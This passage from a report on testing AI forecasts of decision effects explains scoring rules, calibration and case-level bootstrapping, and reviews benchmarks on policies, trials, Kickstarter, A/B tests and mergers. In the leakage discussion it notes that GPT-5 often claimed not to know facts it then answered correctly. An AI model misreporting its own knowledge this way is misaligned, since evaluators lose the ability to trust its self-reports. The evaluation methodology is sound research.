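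For questions with more than two ordered answers, such as "decrease", "stable" and "increase", the ranked probability score penalizes near misses less than distant ones. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) sets out the score for sports forecasts. It adds up the forecast probabilities from the lowest category upwards, does the same for the actual outcome, and averages the squared differences between the two running totals at each boundary between categories. Suppose the outcome is "increase" and two models each give it 40%. The model that puts the other 60% on "stable" scores 0.18, while the one that puts it on "decrease" scores 0.36.

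The same approach works for timing, with follow-up windows as the categories and a final category for "not by the end of the record". A rule that gives credit in proportion to the probability assigned to the correct window would not be proper. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that such a rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of the most likely time.

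A model can predict the size of an effect by giving a range that it expects to contain the true value with 80% probability. Interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value, which should be close to 80% over many questions. Coverage alone is easy to manipulate, because a model can reach 80% by giving very wide ranges for four questions in five and very narrow ones for the rest. A proper score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which it misses, with lower scores being better. If the recorded fall in exports is 21%, a range of 10–30% scores 20, a range of 0–60% scores 60, and a range of 5–15% scores 10 + 60 = 70. The recorded value is itself an estimate, so ranges that are perfectly calibrated for the true effect will contain the recorded value somewhat less than 80% of the time.

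These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The skill measure from the clinical-trial benchmark also applies here. It is 1 − (model's score / baseline's score), which is negative if the model does worse than the baseline. The weakest sensible baseline is to answer 50% every time. A more demanding one is the base rate from comparable decisions outside the test.

### A worked score

The table applies these measures to six possible effects of the 2022 chip controls, with a deadline at the end of August 2024. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

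| Effect | Probability | Occurred | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip exports to China fall | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| China files a WTO complaint | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| The Netherlands and Japan restrict equipment exports | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| The US tightens the controls | 0.1 | Yes | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Dutch equipment exports to China fall | 0.4 | No | 0.16 | 0.51 |
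| The US withdraws the controls | 0.2 | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| **Average** | | | **0.283** | **0.829** |

If the tester counts every probability of at least 0.5 as a prediction, the model predicted two effects and both occurred, so its precision is 100%. It predicted two of the four that occurred, so its recall is 50%. Yet its Brier score of 0.283 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 throughout, which gives it a skill score of −0.13. Its logarithmic score is also worse than the constant forecast's 0.693.

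Precision is high because the model was confident only about the two safest effects, and its mistakes elsewhere don't count. The two effects it missed lower recall equally, although the model gave one a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.1. The Brier score depends on how far off each probability was, and almost half of the total comes from the tightening of the controls. Giving that effect 0.3 instead of 0.1 would have lowered the Brier score to 0.23, better than the constant forecast, without changing precision or recall.

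The model's average absolute error is 0.467, better than the constant forecast's 0.5. On SocietyBench's scale, without its question weights, the model would score 53.3 and appear to have some skill. Absolute error is more favourable here because it doesn't give extra weight to large errors.

The 100% precision is the relevant figure for a user who reads only the firm predictions, although two predictions are far too few to rely on. A user who bases decisions on the probabilities should look at the Brier score. It shows that this model's low probabilities were misleading in this case, but not that they would be in general.

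### Improbable outcomes and calibration

The model gave the tightening a 10% chance, and it happened. This is some evidence against the forecast but doesn't prove it wrong, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If another model had given the tightening a 50% chance, the outcome would be five times as likely under that model's forecast. This would favour the second model, but its better result could easily be due to luck.

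To judge 10% forecasts, the tester has to collect many of them. Out of 100 independent forecasts of 10%, about 10 should come true, and chance alone will usually keep the number between 5 and 16. If 25 come true, the model is underestimating unlikely effects. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match outcomes at every probability level, so that about 30% of its 30% forecasts and about 90% of its 90% forecasts come true.

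Calibration doesn't require much foresight. If 30% of the effects in a test occurred, a model that answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated and can't distinguish one effect from another. The Brier score separates the two abilities. When the tester groups together all n forecasts with the same probability p, and a share o of them come true,

Brier = average of (p − o)² + average of o(1 − o),

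where both averages weight each group by n. The first term measures calibration and the second, called refinement, measures how well the groups separate effects that occur from effects that don't. The model that always answers 30% scores 0 + 0.21. A model that correctly gives half the effects 10% and the other half 50% scores 0 + 0.17. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful.

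### Why the case is the unit of evidence

Effects of the same decision are not independent. If Washington and Beijing had reached a settlement in early 2023, the Dutch and Japanese controls and the tightening would probably not have happened, and a forecaster who expected a settlement would have been right about both. A model that misjudges how governments respond to export controls will get several questions wrong for the same reason. Ten questions about one decision are therefore much weaker evidence than one question about each of ten decisions.

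A standard approximation gives the number of independent questions that N correlated ones are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of questions per case and ρ is the correlation between scores within a case. In the test on Weibo's rule changes, Fan and colleagues asked 40 questions about five changes. If ρ were 0.5, those would be worth about nine independent questions. The range of 5 to 16 for 100 forecasts of 10% also assumes independence. If the forecasts came from ten cases and the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3 within each, the range would be roughly 0 to 21, so even 20 surprises would not be clear evidence of poor calibration.

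The tester can avoid having to guess ρ by computing uncertainty from whole cases, using a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Compute the average score for each case, or the difference between two models' scores.
2. Draw cases at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the scores of the drawn cases.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

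*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of a different subject, explains that resampling individual correlated results instead of whole groups would understate the uncertainty, just as an ordinary significance test does. For one measure, the study had 670 answers to 52 prompts but no record of the individual judgements, so it computed the interval as if there were only 52 observations. Running a model several times on the same cases doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the randomness in the model's answers but adds no new decisions.

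Some cases are also related. For example, the 2022 chip controls and their 2023 tightening involve the same governments and firms, so the tester should sample them as one group.

With few cases, the bootstrap and ordinary error bars are unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a model gets all 20 questions right, that formula gives a margin of error of zero. An exact sign-flip test is safer for comparing two models on a small number of cases. It calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each case's difference were random.

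*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) uses this test to study how precedents affect models' decisions under nine public policies. The average effect was positive for all nine. If effects in either direction were equally likely, all nine would point the same way only 2 times in 512 (2⁹), a p-value of about 0.004. With five cases, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Studies with five decisions, like those by Fan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, therefore can't reach the usual 5% level on this test, even if one model does better on every decision.

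Showing that one model scores better than another takes at least six cases, and six are enough only if all of them favor the same model. A realistic comparison needs more. If the difference between two models' Brier scores varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.10, measuring the average difference to within 0.03 takes about 43 cases, however many questions the tester asks about each.

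## How well models have predicted the effects of decisions

The largest published tests have enough separate cases to compare models with simple baselines, and in most of them the best models do better. But many of these tests score something easier to predict than a downstream effect, such as an event like a merger closing, or the amount of money a new product raises, without comparing that amount with a counterfactual. Only a few tests score a change that a decision caused, and they nearly always specify which effect the model should predict.

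### Policies

GPS-Bench, the benchmark by Le and colleagues, comes closest to a foresight test on public policy. It contains 1,233 laws, bills, regulations and other measures on AI governance. For 679 cases, annotators used cited evidence to code which parties the measure affected, what each party did in public, and whether it gained or lost. The main results concern measures from 2024 onwards.

The benchmark represents the consequences of a measure as a chain in which a provision reaches a party, the party responds, the response changes something such as prices or supply, and that change benefits or harms someone. For China's 2023 restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, the recorded chain is a shock to defence supplies, then new production in allied countries, then a price spike. Models have to write out the whole chain, but the main results cover only whether the measure passes,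 which of 34 kinds of party it affects, and whether each affected party gains or loses. A wrong mechanism or later step therefore doesn't lower a model's score in those results.

| | Score | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Affected parties (F1)** | | about 0.25, naming all 34 |
| One joint pass | 0.39 | |
| Separate agents | 0.28 | |
| **Benefit or harm (macro-F1)** | | 0.39, always the commoner answer |
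| One joint pass | 0.77 | |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | |
| Agents after three rounds of messages | 0.70 | |
| **Passage (balanced accuracy)** | | 0.86, jurisdiction only |
| Bill only | 0.80 | |
| Bill and earlier events | 0.89 | |

In a joint pass, the model considers every party at once. With separate agents, each copy of the model plays one party and judges only that party's position.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. A typical measure affects about 14% of the listed parties, so naming every listed party gives a precision of 0.14, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.25. The separate agents scored barely higher than that, because their outputs marked them as affected far too often. The joint pass did better but was still poor at finding the affected parties.

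The 0.77 for benefit or harm is much more impressive, but Le and colleagues gave the model a list of the parties affected according to the record, so it only had to predict whether each would benefit or be harmed. Someone using the model on a new bill would not have this list.

The scores for predicting whether bills pass are the least useful, partly because the rule based on jurisdiction is so strong. The benchmark's summaries also leak the outcome for most US bills, as Le and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, even though they removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the text. When models saw only the titles of 329 US bills, their balanced accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. Some of that drop must come from having less to read, so it is unknown how much of the 0.80 is due to the leak.

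Of the models behind these results, only GPT-3.5 has a stated training cutoff well before the test period. Le and colleagues give its cutoff as September 2021, and it produced the 0.77 and the 0.39. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B have cutoffs around 2024, so their training data may include some of the outcomes, yet both scored only 0.71 on benefit or harm. GPT-3.5's training data may include some outcomes too. When Le and colleagues asked it directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it got four right. Those answers may have been guesses, or its training data may run later than stated, and six questions are too few to tell.

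The benchmark is also weak evidence about current models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model Le and colleagues tested, got all six of those outcomes right, so they treat its results as an upper limit. On an earlier version of the benchmark with 18 kinds of party, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.82 on benefit or harm, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.79.

Fine-tuning on cases from before 2024 raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 0.60 to 0.72 on benefit or harm, measured against human labels. For affected parties, Le and colleagues report an F1 of 0.62 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.39 before. This comparison is misleading because the fine-tuned model seems to have chosen among 12 broad roles instead of 34. But two much larger models without fine-tuning scored only 0.39 and 0.40 with 12 roles, so fine-tuning probably helped here too.

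The fine-tuned model's best result, 0.85 on benefit or harm, is harder to trust. Another language model wrote some of both the training and test labels, so the fine-tuned model may have learned that model's labeling patterns. The fine-tuned model also belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-72B and probably has a similar cutoff.

Second-order effects begin with how parties respond, and models did much worse at predicting those responses. Le and colleagues tested this separately on 2,466 pairs of a measure and a party. For each pair, the model could choose any of 15 actions, such as complying, lobbying or suing, or none. Always answering "comply" gives an F1 of 0.12, pooled over all predicted actions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.15 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.13. With information about how each party had acted on ten earlier bills, their best scores rose to 0.23 and 0.24.

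In 1,265 of the pairs, the party took no public action. Qwen2.5-72B, the higher-scoring model, recognised only 1% of these because it predicted that almost every party would respond. Models had a similar weakness on the paired economic studies, rarely predicting that a policy would have no significant effect. A company that used such a forecast to decide whom to consult would get a long list of expected opponents, about half of whom would never say anything in public.

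### Measured interventions

Randomised trials provide a firmer answer key than documents do. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used them for what is probably the strongest test so far. Economists often register a plan for a trial before they have results. Vivalt looked for registered studies whose results first became public in 2026, after the tested models' stated cutoffs. The test then worked as follows:

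1. Claude Opus 5 wrote numerical questions from the plan alone, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model received the results.
2. The models being tested read the plan and the questions, without web search or other tools. For each effect they gave a mean forecast and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile.
3. A separate process extracted the results from the finished papers and matched them to the questions. The reviewers of the matches did not see the forecasts.
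4. Vivalt converted forecasts and results to a common unit and compared them.

The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but most had no unique matching result in the papers. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. They cover subjects such as AI tutoring, savings accounts, job-search support and property tax appeals.

The common unit is the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, which allows effects on test scores to be compared with effects on income. If half the people in a control group have a job, the SD of employment is 50 percentage points, so a programme that raises employment by 5 points has an effect of 0.10 SD. A forecast of 7.5 points would be wrong by 0.05 SD, giving a squared error of 0.0025. A forecast that is wrong by 0.5 SD has a squared error a hundred times as large, so a few large errors can make up most of the average squared error.

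| Mean squared error | Results since January 2026 (36 papers) | Results since May 2026 (21 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.074 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.086 | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than the error from always predicting the average effect from the other papers, and 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero. Its median error was 0.053 SD (less than 3 percentage points in the employment example), compared with 0.082 SD for always predicting the average effect.

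These figures understate the model's skill because they include the sampling error in the reported results. Where standard errors were available, Vivalt subtracted the sampling error, and GPT-6 Astra's error fell to 0.015, compared with 0.032 for the average-effect rule.

The ranges were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models tested, between 75% and 83% of the results fell inside them, close to the intended 80%. For GPT-5.1 only 65% did, so its ranges were too narrow. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard an effect was to predict.

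#### Could the models have seen the results?

The models might have seen some of the findings in training. Vivalt relied on the developers' stated cutoffs, and GPT-6 Astra's is 30 April 2026, the day before its test period begins. Some findings might also have circulated earlier in talks or press reports. Vivalt excluded papers with any known earlier disclosure and asked the models to report any results they recalled. The models reported none for the remaining papers, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't seen the results. In the test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 often reported not knowing facts that it then got right.

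The older models are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, nine months before the May results began to appear, yet its error was only slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024, and it still beat both simple rules. Late leakage of results into training data therefore can't explain most of the models' success. Vivalt also removed the papers each model predicted best, up to about half of the sample, and every model still beat the average-effect rule on the rest.

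Some plans also contained hints in the form of pilot results. The plan for a study of discrimination by nursing homes, for example, reported racial gaps of 11 to 20 percentage points in a pilot. Without the papers whose plans reported pilot findings, GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average-effect rule. Only three of the 21 papers were excluded, but they accounted for 611 of the 862 questions. Vivalt weights papers equally in the main results, so those three could not dominate the score.

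#### How demanding the comparison is

The simple rules ignore what each study is about, so a model can beat them with only some sense of which treatments and outcomes go with large effects. Part of the models' advantage may come just from knowing which outcome a study measured, because some outcomes are easier to change than others. Researchers could measure how much by using Koyun's method of hiding the treatment.

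A researcher would more likely start from earlier studies of the same kind of programme. Vivalt approximated this by taking an older collection of development studies and predicting each study's result from the others on the same intervention and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, far above GPT-6 Astra's, but the older studies had larger effects. After Vivalt rescaled those effects to match the size of those in the studies since May, the error was 0.035 and GPT-6 Astra's advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.116). The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies also differ in other ways.

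Well-documented trials may also be easier to predict than most decisions. Models tended to do better when the plan was longer, and a registered plan specifies the treatment, participants and outcome far more exactly than most laws do. Two of the original 39 studies were not randomised and examined actual policies (school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with US food benefits). They are too few to show whether models predict the effects of public policies as well as the results of trials.

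#### Earlier work on experiments

Vivalt did not have people forecast the same effects. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared model and expert forecasts in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, using a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, but only 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was one experiment, and correlation measures only whether larger forecasts go with larger effects, so a forecaster who predicted twice the actual size of every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

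Other researchers have models simulate an experiment's participants and calculate the effect from the simulated answers. Vivalt reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues did this in a 2026 article in *Nature*, mainly for survey experiments in psychology and political science. Those results are less relevant to predicting the effects of decisions, because people's survey answers can differ from what they do when a policy affects them.

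Simulated participants also seem to be worse at reproducing how an effect depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and distorted effect sizes. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when a fine works only if the contract already threatens something worse. A model that misses interactions can therefore predict the usual effect correctly but be wrong when circumstances are unusual. The same source mentions a system that correctly predicted about 78% of the results of 276 field experiments in economics. If those findings were public before the models' training cutoffs, some of that accuracy may come from memory.

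### Launches and corporate choices

There is much less evidence on business decisions, but one of the tests was prospective, which gives it the best protection against leakage. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested predictions about 30 US technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay for products before they exist. The predictions were complete by 2 November 2025, and the researchers deposited them publicly before the outcomes were known, so no outcome could leak.

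GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each of the 30 projects, leaving out the project's name, the platform and the money raised so far. Each model then read all 435 pairs of summaries twice, once in each order, and chose the project in each pair that it predicted would raise more. Its ranking was based on how many times it chose each project. The human forecasters were 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30 projects without using any technology.

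| | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). This second comparison also favours the models, because the best of about 20 models is more likely to have been lucky than the best of three people. The average model is a fairer comparison, and its correlation of 0.51 was still slightly above the best investor's.

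The managers were at another disadvantage because together they made only about 1,040 comparisons, an average of one or two for each pair in a given order. Their ranking therefore combined hundreds of different standards, while a model applied the same standard to all 870 comparisons. More judgements per pair might have improved the managers' ranking.

The managers did much better at picking the biggest successes. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, and the top five raised almost 90% of the total. The managers' top five picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's picks raised 50% as much. Twelve forecasters, eleven of them models, chose five projects that raised more than 83% as much as the actual top five. For someone choosing what to fund, the managers were about as useful as the leading models. However, this measure depends on a handful of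 projects, so changing one pick could change a forecaster's score a lot.

Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, this time with models only. The correlations were slightly lower, and the models' rankings in the two tests correlated at about 0.54. GPT-5 variants and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well both times, so their results are unlikely to be due to chance, but the test can't reliably distinguish models of similar ability.

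A model can rank projects well without being able to predict the effect of a decision. For example, it might predict that a polished gadget will raise more money than an obscure one, but not what would happen if the maker changed the price. The outcome was also just weeks away and depended only on the buyers. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that the task leaves out competitors' reactions and long time horizons.

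#### Predicting the effect of a product change

In an A/B test, a company measures the effect of a choice by showing each of two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and comparing how many buy or sign up. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash predicted the winners of 330 real tests from screenshots. Its Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) was 0.141, with a confidence interval from 0.034 to 0.248. That would correspond to about 57% accuracy if the two versions in each test were equally likely to win.

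Even this small success is doubtful. An agency that advises companies on web design had selected most of the cases, and 44% of its declared winners came from tests without a statistically significant difference. On the significant tests alone, kappa was 0.108 and the interval included zero. The model's predictions matched the agency's declared winners more often when the difference was not significant, which suggests that the predictions reflected the same ideas about good page design as the agency's choices.

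Fifteen experts who judged the same kind of material did no better. They agreed with each other fairly often (a kappa of 0.53) but matched the real outcomes no more often than chance. Because their opinions were so similar, together they provided only about as much information as 1.8 independent experts. Scoring the model against their consensus would have measured how conventional its judgments were rather than how accurate they were.

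The contrast with Kickstarter is probably largely due to how much the options differed. Some projects raised thousands of times as much as others, whereas two versions of a page may differ only in a heading or a button. The models were also different, so we can't determine the cause from these two results. Still, most decisions inside a company are more like choosing between versions of a page than between unrelated ventures.

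#### Mergers

In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) predicted the outcomes of 404 large corporate takeovers announced between February and December 2025. Their system collects merger agreements, regulatory filings and other dated documents, then estimates the probabilities that each deal will close as announced, attract a higher bid or collapse. They used only models with training cutoffs before the test period and kept the system off the open web.

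About 84% of the deals closed, so the Brier score (lower is better) was weighted to make closings and failures count equally. The fine-tuned system scored 0.151, a conventional statistical model 0.186, and probabilities derived from share prices 0.199. Frontier models that read the same documents without fine-tuning scored between 0.201 and 0.259. None of them beat the share-price probabilities, and at least one did worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

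Much of the improvement came from training on past mistakes and successes. For older deals, the researchers told a model the outcome and had it write an analysis identifying the evidence that should have counted most. Without that guidance, the final system's score was 0.032 worse. Models could learn from other historical decisions in the same way, provided the test cases come after the training cases, as they did here.

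The test is rigorous, but it covers events only until the deal closes or fails, so it doesn't score predictions of whether a merger raises prices, eliminates jobs or leads rivals to merge as well.

### Specified effects and unprompted ones

Even the strongest tests cover only part of what a user would want from foresight.

| | What the models predicted | Is there a counterfactual? | People on the same cases |
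|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Affected parties; benefit or harm | Judged from documents | None |
| Vivalt | Size of a specified effect | Yes, nearly always from randomisation | None |
| Lippert and colleagues | Size of effects in one experiment | Yes, from the experiment | 119 experts |
| Csaszar and colleagues | Which project raises more money | No | 346 managers, three investors |
| *The Judge Knows When It Knows* | Which page version wins | Yes, from randomisation | 15 experts |
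| Jajal and colleagues | Whether a deal closes | No | Investors, through share prices |

In every row, the tester specified the outcome to predict or supplied a list to choose from. The same is true of the Weibo task, the 40 published policy findings and SocietyBench. Models may do much worse when they have to generate possible effects themselves.

In Le and colleagues' leakage checks, GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did better when choosing from options than when writing the answer themselves. GPT-3.5 picked the real later event from four options 75% of the time, or 88% with background on the parties and earlier events. When it had to write down the parties' actions itself, it produced 35% of the recorded ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right event 80–83% of the time and produced 45–55% of the recorded actions.

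The size of the gap is unreliable, because a guess among four options is right 25% of the time and a strict matching rule can reject good answers. Both models had also recalled later outcomes in the direct probes. This makes the low figures more striking, since even a model that probably knew much of what had happened listed only about half of it.

Most of the outcomes also came soon after the decisions. Kickstarter campaigns end within weeks, and even large takeovers usually close within a year. Vivalt's sample includes a two-year school experiment, but a trial normally ends before other institutions have adapted to the change. Le and colleagues have the best material for testing predictions of later consequences, with 214 causal maps that trace measures through several stages of effects. They have not yet scored the later stages and propose registering predictions about them before the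 outcomes are known.
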